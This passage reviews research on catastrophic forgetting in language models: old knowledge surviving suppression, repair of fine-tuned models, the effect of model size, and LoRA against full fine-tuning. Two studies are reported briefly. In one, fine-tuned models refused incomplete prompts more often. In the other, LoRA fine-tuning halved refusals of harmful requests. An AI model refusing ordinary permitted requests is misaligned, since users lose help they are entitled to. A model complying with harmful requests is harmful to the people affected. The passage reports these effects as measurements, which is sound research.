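If a steady push causes suppression and random drift causes erasure, cutting the learning rate tenfold makes suppression take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. By the time the slower run has suppressed a behaviour, its weights have drifted at random only about a third as far (1/√10) as the faster run's had when it suppressed the same behaviour. This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that low learning rates cause less forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss.

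Luo and colleagues checked the prediction at three learning rates η, the highest ten times the lowest. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η, and those for the representations coincided when plotted against the number of steps times η².

They also changed the training loss to ignore any token whose score was already more than 8 below the highest. This removed the continuing pressure against rules the model had stopped using. The share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression cannot have caused the decay. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed the decay, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run without slowing suppression. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, made the representations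 decay sooner when it was strong.

Prompting and retraining were less reliable ways to tell whether knowledge had survived. When Luo and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model the first half of a sentence that used deleted rules, it usually interpreted that half correctly but then continued with rules that had been kept. The prompt did not bring back the old behaviour, although the representations were still there.

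In the retraining test, which used a single run, the model relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels after brief fine-tuning much faster than an untrained network learned them. With longer fine-tuning, relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because the deleted rules had become ever less probable. Slow relearning can therefore indicate deep suppression as well as erasure. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned model was slower than an untrained network even after brief fine-tuning.

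### The same test with French and English

To check the result on natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost vanished from its output well before 100 steps.

The model's knowledge of French lasted longer. It took about 100 steps for its representations of coherent French sentences to start resembling those of the same sentences with the words shuffled. At about the same point, it began to lose the ability to use French context when predicting English. When training on both languages resumed, a model taken from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. A model taken from step 1,000 needed nearly as much training as one that had never seen French.

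The order of events matches that in the artificial-language experiment, but the model's knowledge of French did not last long. A hundred steps is 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of what the model had seen in pretraining, so a longer fine-tuning run could go well past the point where suppression turns into erasure. Luo and colleagues also used a small model and only one fine-tuning seed. They used only one learning rate, so they did not test the scaling with η on natural text.

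The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French alone, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which is much less like English. They also fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single style of indentation or string formatting in code. They found a similar separation in these models only "in limited cases".

### Old facts that return without retraining

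In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues found that a model recovered some old facts while training only on new ones. They pretrained a transformer on biographies of 4,000 invented people, drawing the answers (employers, birthplaces and so on) for half of them from one pool and for the other half from a second pool. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second pool. Its recall of the first half collapsed, partly returned as it learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. The first half never reappeared in training, so the facts that came back must have survived in the weights.

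Their explanation is that questions about different people share most of their wording, so training on the new people pushes the hidden states for everyone in the same direction, towards the second pool of answers. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 6, the next best answer in its own pool 4, and the best answer in the other pool 3. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in the other pool, that pool's best answer rises to 8 and wins. The right answer still leads its own pool by 2, so the model will give it again if the shift disappears.

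The shift does shrink later. The network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less of that length for the part that identifies each person. Early in training this does no harm, since the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has started to learn about them individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reduces it. But changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating, and they cause the slow decline at the end.

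Palit and colleagues saw the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B when they taught it random facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products, the old facts never recovered on their own. The type of product gives a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. The weight edit described earlier, which removes the strongest direction of each update, still restored most of the old facts. A lasting drop in accuracy can therefore be mostly suppression, although the evidence from real language models comes from one model and 422 old facts.

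In both this account and the two-timescale study, old behaviour disappears quickly while the knowledge behind it decays slowly. In the artificial language, the decay came from random drift, whereas Palit and colleagues traced it to old facts moving towards the answers of the new facts they most resembled.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Two methods published in 2026 aim to restore lost abilities without training the damaged model further. The simpler one, from *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It subtracts one set from the other and breaks down each matrix of changes into directions ranked by strength. It keeps the strong directions, on the theory that they carry the new skill, and discards the weak ones as noise from training on small random batches. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.9 times the median strength.

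Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and gave each resulting model nine other tests. In 30 of the 126 comparisons, the score fell by at least three percentage points. The repair recovered 80.9% of the lost points on average and kept 97.3% of the score on the new task. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, bringing the score back to about 82%.

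The method uses no data, so it cannot teach the model anything, but discarding part of the change moves the model back towards its original weights, which contain everything it used to know. Discarding all of the change would restore every old ability, even if fine-tuning had erased them all. Blending the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76.3% of the lost points and did better than the spectral method in the worst case. These results show that much of the damage can be removed while keeping the new skill, but not that the damaged model still held the old knowledge. The same objection applies to the weight edit by Palit and colleagues, though not to the facts that returned during training.

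The two edits are also nearly opposites, since Abro and Tahir keep the strongest directions and Palit and colleagues remove the strongest one. Both could work if they repair different kinds of damage. A shift common to all the new facts would be concentrated in one strong direction, while random drift would be spread over many weak ones. Neither paper compares the two edits on the same model.

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attach a side network that corrects the final hidden states and adds about 0.13% to the model's size. A second network generates the side network's weights by comparing the activations of the fine-tuned and base models on 150 unlabelled prompts. To train this second network, they first had to make repairs for nine other fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

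They tested the method on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of their score in the specialist field. Before the repair, the models averaged about 82% of the base score on the general tests, so the repair recovered a little over three fifths of the loss.

Some of that gain is new learning. Tang and colleagues trained the repairs on labelled examples for the same kinds of test, and several repaired models beat the base model. Qwen scored 51.4% on the ARC science questions before any fine-tuning, and 70.4% after fine-tuning on reading comprehension followed by repair. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 64.0% to 28.1% after fine-tuning on contract clauses, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The repair raised it only to 28.4%.

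### What survival implies for separable storage

A model's output can change without any change in the features that store its knowledge, so a sharp fall in test scores is not evidence that old and new knowledge share the same storage. The survival of old knowledge also does not prove that it was stored separately. Palit and colleagues reproduced the collapse and recovery in a small associative memory in which any two inputs overlapped by about 0.5. In the linear memory described earlier, learning one item badly disturbs another when they overlap that much. But if learning the new items shifts all the old ones in the same way, the differences between the old items survive, and undoing the shift recovers the old items.

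The artificial language offers more support for separation. The deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and Luo and colleagues argue that the average update neither harmed nor protected the model's ability to read them. If old knowledge is stored separately, it should behave this way, changing only through random drift. The same rules could be well protected when the model read them but vulnerable when it wrote them, because next-token probabilities must sum to one and any gain for the kept rules is a loss for the deleted ones. The experiment did not vary the amount of pretraining, so it cannot show whether more pretraining would have increased the protection.

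*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) compares pretrained classifiers with classifiers trained from scratch. It measures forgetting both at the network's own output layer and with a new linear classifier trained on the network's frozen features. Replaying a small amount of old data was generally enough to keep the features of old classes distinguishable, but protecting the output layer required far more replay. Pretrained networks lost almost nothing in their features, even with minimal replay.

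This fits the idea that pretraining protects stored features, but the features may have suited the old tasks before the networks trained on those tasks, as in Ramasesh and colleagues' frozen ResNet101. If pretraining supplies nearly everything a task needs, a probe will still separate the task's classes after later training, even if the network lost what it learned from the task itself.

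## Whether larger language models forget less

Studies of language models disagree about the effect of size. In the film-review experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, which tested models of up to 8.6 billion parameters, larger models did better on old and new text combined. A year later, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that forgetting got worse as models grew from about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured forgetting and what they held constant across model sizes.

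### Why size seemed to hurt in 2023

Luo and colleagues trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models already trained to follow instructions, on five writing tasks in a row. The models had 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. The tasks were simplifying a text, replying with empathy in a conversation, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints such as a required word. For every size, they used 100,000 training examples, three passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.00002.

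After each task, they tested general skills that the training did not cover. Their forgetting score is the percentage by which a test score has fallen since the start, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it rose from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4% for the largest. On six reasoning tests, it rose from 6.7% to 13.6%.

Luo and colleagues pointed out a likely reason. The larger models started with higher scores, but all the models ended at similar levels, close to what guessing would give. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model started at 27.2% and would have lost only 8% of its score by falling to 25%. The largest started at 33.1% and would have lost 24%. The largest model would therefore have had the worst forgetting score even if every model had fallen to 25%.

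The models' scores had more room to fall on the reading test, which uses exam questions with four options. Correcting the published scores for guessing with the formula described earlier, (4*a* − 1)/3, changes the ranking.

| BLOOMZ model | MMLU, start and end | Reported forgetting on MMLU | Reading, start and end | Reading ability kept, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2%, 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8%, 27.3% | 19% |
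| 1.7 billion | 28.7%, 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7%, 30.1% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 30.0%, 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3%, 31.4% | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1%, 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8%, 33.1% | 34% |

The largest model kept the largest share of its reading ability, although its reported forgetting on that test (26.8%) was well above the smallest model's (18.0%). The reasoning tests have two to five options per question, so guessing would score about 37% on average. The smallest model lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the largest lost about 44%, with no steady trend in between. The experiment therefore gives little support to the view that larger models forget less or to the view that they forget more, and it doesn't show that larger models are more fragile.

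Whether a larger model forgets less can depend on whether forgetting is measured by the number of correct answers lost or by the share lost. Suppose a small model answers 30 of 100 open-ended questions correctly before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, while a large model goes from 70 to 55. The large model loses more correct answers (15 against 10) but a smaller share of them (21% against 33%). After fine-tuning, it still answers 35 more questions correctly than the small model.

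Forgetting also varied more among models of similar size than between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned three other models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same five tasks. Forgetting on MMLU was 13.5% for BLOOM (the model from which BLOOMZ was made), 34.6% for LLaMA and 18.1% for Alpaca, which is LLaMA after training on 52,000 general instructions. The LLaMA and Alpaca runs used a different learning-rate schedule from the others but the same settings as each other, so Alpaca's earlier instruction training probably explains much of the gap between the two.

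### A formula for size, data and replay

Loss on old text can keep rising after a model's test answers have become random guesses, so it can show forgetting that test scores miss. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured this rise in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails, computer code and court opinions, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. In some runs they mixed in some of the original web text, up to 5% of the fine-tuning mixture.

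A model that trains for too long on a small dataset starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind. Bethune and colleagues took each model at the point just before that happened and measured its loss on web text. The results fitted this formula:

loss on old text after fine-tuning = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B*p*) × N)^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and *p* the share of replayed text. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. The exponent α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81, so making the model ten times larger shrinks the middle term by 52% to 85%. The exponent β ranged from 0.10 to 0.48, so using ten times more fine-tuning data multiplies that term by 1.3 to 3.

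For scientific papers the fitted constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula gives these increases in loss:

| Parameters | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 334 million | 0.19 nats | 0.09 nats |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 nats | 0.07 nats |

In the formula, replay multiplies model size. With B = 544 and *p* = 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 5.44, so replaying 1% of old text protects this kind of model as much as making it 6.4 times larger. Across the twelve kinds of text, the multiplier at 1% ranges from about 3.6 for court opinions to 92 for mathematics exercises. Replay at that level did not make the models noticeably worse at the new text, and in one run it required only about 600,000 tokens of old text.

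Bethune and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that a model uses some of its parameters for the old text and some for the new, and that a small model has too few for both. The formula would fit equally well if the parameters were not divided this way. Limited capacity also doesn't easily explain why replay works so well, here or in the experiments by Marek and colleagues, because replay adds no parameters.

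The constant E, which was 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text, doesn't depend on model size or replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate and fine-tuning began at a higher one, which would undo some of the improvement from the end of pretraining even if the model trained only on its original data. E accounts for more than half of the forgetting predicted for the largest model in the table.

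Differences in learning rate may also distort the comparison between sizes. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at one thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore trained at less than a third of the smaller models' rate, and a lower rate can by itself reduce forgetting. A test of the formula partly reduces this concern. When they fitted it only to the three smaller models, which shared one rate, and to the smaller datasets, it predicted the loss of the two larger models on more data with an average error of 0.83%. The benefit of size was therefore visible among models trained at the same rate. But an error of 0.83% on a loss of 3 nats is about 0.025 nats, which is large compared with the total rise of 0.11 nats, so the formula is much less certain for the larger models than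 for the smaller ones.

In this study, the smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and the larger ones lost much less. But each bit of progress takes more computation in a larger model, and when Bethune and colleagues converted the forgetting into hours of computing time, the larger models had lost more.

### Model size relative to the amount of new data

In translation, researchers can test for forgetting by fine-tuning a model on some language pairs and checking how well it still translates others. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, compared two sizes of the dedicated translation model M2M-124 (175 and 615 million parameters), two sizes of the general model Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion), and Llama 3 (8 billion). They used one dataset of 117,000 sentence pairs linking English with five other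 languages, and another of 54 million linking English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog.

The larger version of each model forgot less. After training on the large dataset, the smaller M2M model got worse at translating directly between Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, which the training data paired only with English. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell from 60.5 to 53.0. The larger M2M model improved on the same pairs. But both sizes almost completely lost the ability to translate into Indonesian, which was missing from the fine-tuning data.

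More data also caused more forgetting. The two datasets differ in quality and in languages, so Liu and Niehues repeated the test with samples of the larger one. With 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair, performance on the language pairs left out of training hardly changed. With 120,000, it began to fall, especially for translation into languages missing from the training data. With 1.2 million, the forgetting was severe.

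Liu and Niehues conclude that the size of the model relative to the amount of new data matters most. In the formula from Bethune and colleagues, forgetting also falls with model size and rises with the amount of new data, but it does not depend only on the ratio between them. α is larger than β in all twelve kinds of text, so if the model and the dataset both grow tenfold, the ratio stays the same but the middle term shrinks by between 32% and 64%. For scientific papers, a model needs only about 2.5 times as many parameters to offset ten times as much data. These figures come from ordinary text prediction, and Liu and Niehues did not test whether translation models with the same ratio forget equally.

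Their largest model was also the main exception to the rule. On the small dataset, where the others forgot little, Llama 3 got much worse at translating between two non-English languages that it had been fine-tuned to translate only to and from English. Its COMET score fell from 63.8 to 57.2 because it often wrote in the wrong language. The fine-tuning data paired every German sentence with an English one, so the model learned to respond to German in English, even when the instruction asked for Czech. It produced the requested language 85% of the time before fine-tuning and 22% of the time afterwards.

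When Liu and Niehues instead fine-tuned Llama 3 with instructions written in the target language, it produced the right language 82% of the time and its score rose to 70.9. Changing the instructions could not have increased the model's capacity or taught it Czech. The original drop therefore came mostly from producing the wrong language, much like the suppression of French in the experiment by Luo, Lee and colleagues. A large model can learn a misleading pattern as easily as a small one, and perhaps from fewer examples.

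How the language was specified also mattered within a single model size. M2M uses a special token for each language, while Qwen normally receives a written instruction. When Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model with language tokens, its average score for translation into languages missing from the fine-tuning data was 60.9, compared with 65.3 with written instructions and 64.0 before fine-tuning. Changing the format turned a small gain into a loss, so comparisons between the M2M and Qwen models provide little evidence about the effect of size.

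### Counting the answers that released models lost

The models in the formula above are small by current standards. Harmon and colleagues tested larger, already released models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on twelve public tests before and after a stage of training. For each model, they counted the questions it no longer answered correctly, using the correction for guessing described earlier. They also calculated how many questions it could answer at the start without guessing, which is the most it could forget.

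The table gives their totals for the Qwen2.5 family. Each figure in brackets is the loss divided by the most that the model could have lost.

| Stage of training | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model trained to follow instructions | 8.5 points (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| General model pretrained further on code | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
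| Code model trained to follow instructions | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| Instruction model trained on a few worked solutions (s1.1) | not tested | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

Measured in points, the loss falls steadily with model size in three of the four rows. In the fourth, further pretraining on code, it rises up to 14 billion parameters and then falls. Measured as a share of each model's initial knowledge, the loss falls with size in all four rows, though by less than one percentage point between 3 and 7 billion parameters in the code row. This is the strongest evidence that larger language models forget proportionally less in practice.

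The pattern does not hold for every subject. When the general models learned to follow instructions, their losses on logic fell from 10.9 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.6 at 32 billion. But in a category that Harmon and colleagues call knowledge, the losses from the smallest model to the largest were 6.8, 15.0, 23.4 and 15.3 points, so even the 32-billion-parameter model lost more than the smallest. This category mixes general-knowledge questions with reading comprehension and object counting, so its results are not evidence about stored facts in general. The smallest model also lost the fewest points in a category called culture, which consists of questions about sports and film recommendations.

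The results for longer training on reasoning were also less regular. A model trained to reason about code lost 17.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 14.9 at 14 billion. In the OpenThinker series, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 12.6 points and a 32-billion-parameter model lost only 2.9. However, these two models belong to different versions of the series, and a later 7-billion-parameter version lost 8.4. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for this kind of training.

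Models may retain the knowledge behind some of these lost answers. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes answered an ordinary question and then wrote a program, which made the answer hard to extract. Showing the models a few examples of the right format greatly reduced the apparent forgetting. If larger models are better at keeping to a format after fine-tuning, they will appear to forget less than smaller models even when both retain the same knowledge.

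Random variation could also favour the larger models. Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions when its answer is uncertain. The correction for guessing doesn't remove variation that comes from partial knowledge. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they believe barely changed in training, still lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4. Both figures could well be higher for a small model, since small models' answers are uncertain more often, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

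### Changes in behaviour as well as knowledge

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) counted more kinds of change as forgetting and found no consistent relation between forgetting and model size. They used 28 benchmarks to test what a model can do, how it behaves by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They tested seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical, at the same learning rate of 0.000001.

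Large models could lose a lot of ability in one area and almost none in another. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 0.4% on a hard version of MMLU, but its scores on tests in other languages fell by 16.4%. Testing only general knowledge would not have detected this forgetting.

Larger models seemed to retain some abilities better. Smaller models lost more of their accuracy in citing sources. Mathematical ability declined most in small and medium-sized models (up to 14 billion parameters). These models also lost more of their ability to give complete answers and to produce output in a required format, and they refused more often when a prompt was incomplete. Thede and colleagues found no clear trend with size in multilingual skill, programming, reasoning or the formatting of answers.

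Model family often mattered more than size. After fine-tuning on legal data, the Gemma models gave much shorter answers, and their score for length and detail fell by 39%. The score fell by 36% for Llama but only 3% for Qwen. These differences make the size comparison hard to interpret, because the large group consists of one Llama and one Qwen model, while the small group consists of one Gemma and one Qwen model. Several problems that seemed to affect smaller models occurred mainly in Gemma and Llama, so part of the apparent benefit of size may come from the absence of a large Gemma model. The large Qwen model's effective size is also uncertain, because it activates only some of its parameters for each token.

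Some of these changes involve no forgetting. A model trained on short legal answers will learn to write short answers, and a larger model may learn this just as well. Thede and colleagues note that such changes can be useful in some applications. Their result is good evidence that size does not prevent fine-tuning from changing a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether larger models lose less stored knowledge, because they tested only seven models and did not train them to the same level on the new material.

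### What the studies held equal

| Study | Sizes | Kept the same for each size | Measure of forgetting | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion (BLOOMZ) | Data, number of passes, learning rate | Percentage fall in test scores, with no correction for guessing | Forgot more |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Data; roughly the same pretraining tokens per parameter; stopped at each model's best loss on new text | Rise in loss on old text | Forgot less |
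| Liu and Niehues | 175 and 615 million (M2M); 0.5 and 7 billion (Qwen) | Data | Change in translation quality for untrained pairs of languages | Forgot less within each family |
| Harmon and colleagues | 3 to 32 billion (Qwen2.5) | Family and stage of training, with the developers' own settings | Right answers that became wrong, corrected for guessing | Lost a smaller share overall, with exceptions by subject |
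| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion | Data, one pass, learning rate | Percentage change on 28 benchmarks, including behaviour | No consistent difference |

None of these studies trained every model to the same target loss on the new data, so differences in how much the models forgot might reflect differences in how much they learned. Marek and colleagues did aim for equal loss on the new text. Among their models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones still forgot less, but most of the models were tiny.

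Using the same learning rate for every size does not solve this problem, because a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. The two studies in the table that used one rate for all sizes were the only two that found no benefit from size. Bethune and colleagues used a lower rate for their two largest models and found a benefit. This pattern may be a coincidence, since there are so few studies and Bethune and colleagues' three smaller models showed the benefit at a single rate. But developers usually train larger models at lower rates, so part of the advantage users see in large models could come from the lower rates.

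### Why a smaller proportional loss does not identify the cause

This evidence best fits the limited claim that, within one model family and after similar training, a larger model usually loses a smaller share of its general knowledge and skill. It may still lose more points on a test, as in the invented example, and it can lose a particular ability or habit just as badly as a smaller model. A large model from one family may also forget more than a small model from another.

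Both separable storage and spare capacity predict this limited version, because the studies changed pretraining along with model size. The largest model in the experiments by Bethune and colleagues had about 31 times as many parameters as the smallest and had trained on about 20 times as much text (100 billion tokens against 5.1 billion). The extra text could have protected what the model knew if pretraining separates that knowledge, and the extra parameters could have protected it if spare capacity matters. Their formula contains only the number of parameters, but the amount of pretraining text increased with that number in their data, so the formula doesn't distinguish the two effects.

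Comparisons within released model families have a different problem, because developers often pretrain the small and large models on similar amounts of text, which gives the small ones far more tokens per parameter. The small models may then forget more because more of their capacity is already in use, or because long pretraining has left them at sharper points of the loss. Larger models also tend to predict the new material better before fine-tuning starts, so they may need smaller changes to learn it, regardless of how they store what they already know.

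To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to pretrain models of several sizes, each size on several amounts of text, then fine-tune them all to the same loss on new data. Bethune and colleagues considered varying size and pretraining separately but decided pretraining so many models would cost too much.

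## Full fine-tuning compared with low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model by two methods holds size, pretraining and stored knowledge fixed. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 to save memory, trains only a small addition to the frozen weights. Many practitioners expect LoRA to forget less because it trains so few parameters. Some experiments support this and others contradict it, mostly because they compared the methods at different settings.

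### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning can replace a weight matrix W with any matrix of the same shape. LoRA keeps W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

fine-tuned matrix = W + (α/r) × B × A

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank, r, is 16. A is then 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16. A condenses the input into 16 numbers, and B converts those numbers into a change in the output. Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

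The user also chooses α, and the addition from the adapter (the trained pair of matrices) is multiplied by α divided by the rank. Setting α to twice the rank keeps this multiplier at 2. If α stays at 8, the multiplier falls from 1 at rank 8 to about 0.03 at rank 256, which can limit how much a high-rank adapter learns.

A low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. In the linear memory described earlier, learning one new pair adds a rank-one matrix to the weights. A rank-one adapter could make the same change and would disturb the old answers just as much.

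### LoRA learns less and forgets less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. For each subject, they trained on questions and answers for up to 16 passes and on ordinary text for up to 20 billion tokens. They measured old abilities by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 0.33.

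After 16 passes through the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on the old tests and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After 16 passes through the mathematics questions, the scores were almost equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256.

LoRA also learned less in most of these settings, which could explain why it forgot less. The published scores allow a fairer comparison between runs with similar scores on either the new task or the old tests. In the table, the first two rows have similar scores on the new task, and the last two have similar scores on the old tests.

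| Training data | Full fine-tuning: new task, old tests | LoRA at rank 256: new task, old tests |
|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | 0.497, 0.446 (8 passes) | 0.498, 0.631 (4 passes) |
| Programming text | 0.218, 0.599 (4 billion tokens) | 0.224, 0.617 (20 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics questions | 0.641, 0.599 (2 passes) | 0.625, 0.599 (4 passes) |
| Mathematics text | 0.293, 0.618 (20 billion tokens) | 0.202, 0.616 (20 billion tokens) |

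LoRA did much better on the programming questions. When both methods had trained on 20 billion tokens of programming text, LoRA scored 0.072 higher on the old tests, but the gap was only 0.018 between runs that had learned about the same amount. In mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more for the same amount of forgetting. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seemed to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, and that it was hard to tell whether the methods differed fundamentally.

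Whether full fine-tuning or LoRA forgets more can depend on the length of training. When Biderman and colleagues trained models on a broad mixture of instructions, full fine-tuning forgot less than LoRA after two passes over the data and more after six. The learning rate could also matter, but they varied only the length of training and used the rate at which each method learned best. LoRA's best rates were about ten times those for full fine-tuning.

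"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also examined how full fine-tuning on programming text changed the weights. Reproducing 90% of the variance in these changes would take 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, which could explain why LoRA learned less. But adding a little random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, so much of that rank may contribute nothing to the new skill.

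### Forgetting as a function of fine-tuning loss

If LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, forgetting should depend on the loss reached on the new data and hardly at all on the rank. Kalajdzievski (2024) found this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. He fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B at six LoRA ranks from 8 to 256, once on instructions and once on recent news articles. He measured forgetting as the distance between the fine-tuned model's predictions on encyclopedia text and the original model's.

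Forgetting rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell. A linear fit accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on the instructions and 97.4% on the news articles. On the instructions, each drop of 0.1 in the loss came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting. Changing the rank mostly moved a model along this line, so a lower rank reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less.

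Even the smallest adapter could greatly change the model's behaviour. The model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests before training on the instructions at rank 8, and only 16 afterwards.

This measure of forgetting counts any change in the predictions, including an improvement. In one run, about a third of the model's answers changed, but accuracy on science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. The main analysis also included only LoRA runs, and its straight line tended to underestimate forgetting when Kalajdzievski applied it to other fine-tuning methods and to very different numbers of trained parameters. The result is good evidence about the effect of rank within LoRA, but weaker evidence about how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning.

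### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy while changing the weights in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They found that some of the top-ranked singular vectors after LoRA training had low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix, and called these vectors intruder dimensions.

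A new direction can be unlike any of the original directions even though they span the whole space, because it can mix thousands of them in small amounts. In a layer 4,096 wide, a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/64 with each original direction. If the strongest original direction has strength 10 and LoRA adds a random one of strength 12, the new one will rank first and resemble none of the original directions.

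Shuttleworth and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, and found intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to 256. A LoRA model of rank 2,048 had none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest directions.

Models trained on a single task usually forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, this was true even when both methods reached about the same accuracy, so LoRA's advantage there did not come from learning less.

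The advantage depended on the settings, however. At high learning rates, rank-8 LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning without becoming more accurate on the new task. Fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also led to more forgetting at similar accuracy. The reversal was clearest when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, with each task's adapter merged into the weights before the next one was trained. LoRA models of every rank forgot the earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each new adapter had added its own intruder dimensions to the weights.

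Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing it to 30% of its original strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting.

But weakening an intruder dimension also undoes part of the fine-tuning, and moving the weights back towards their original values can restore old abilities by itself, as in the repairs by Abro and Tahir. The control doesn't rule out this explanation, because weakening an original direction damages the pretrained matrix instead of undoing the fine-tuning. A better control would undo an equally large part of LoRA's change that contains no intruder dimension.

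Sawada and Goyal (2026) found in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* that such directions are not unique to LoRA. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. Every method that learned the mixture well, including ordinary training of the same layers, put most of its change into directions with no close counterpart in the original weights. The methods that avoided these directions hardly learned the mixture.

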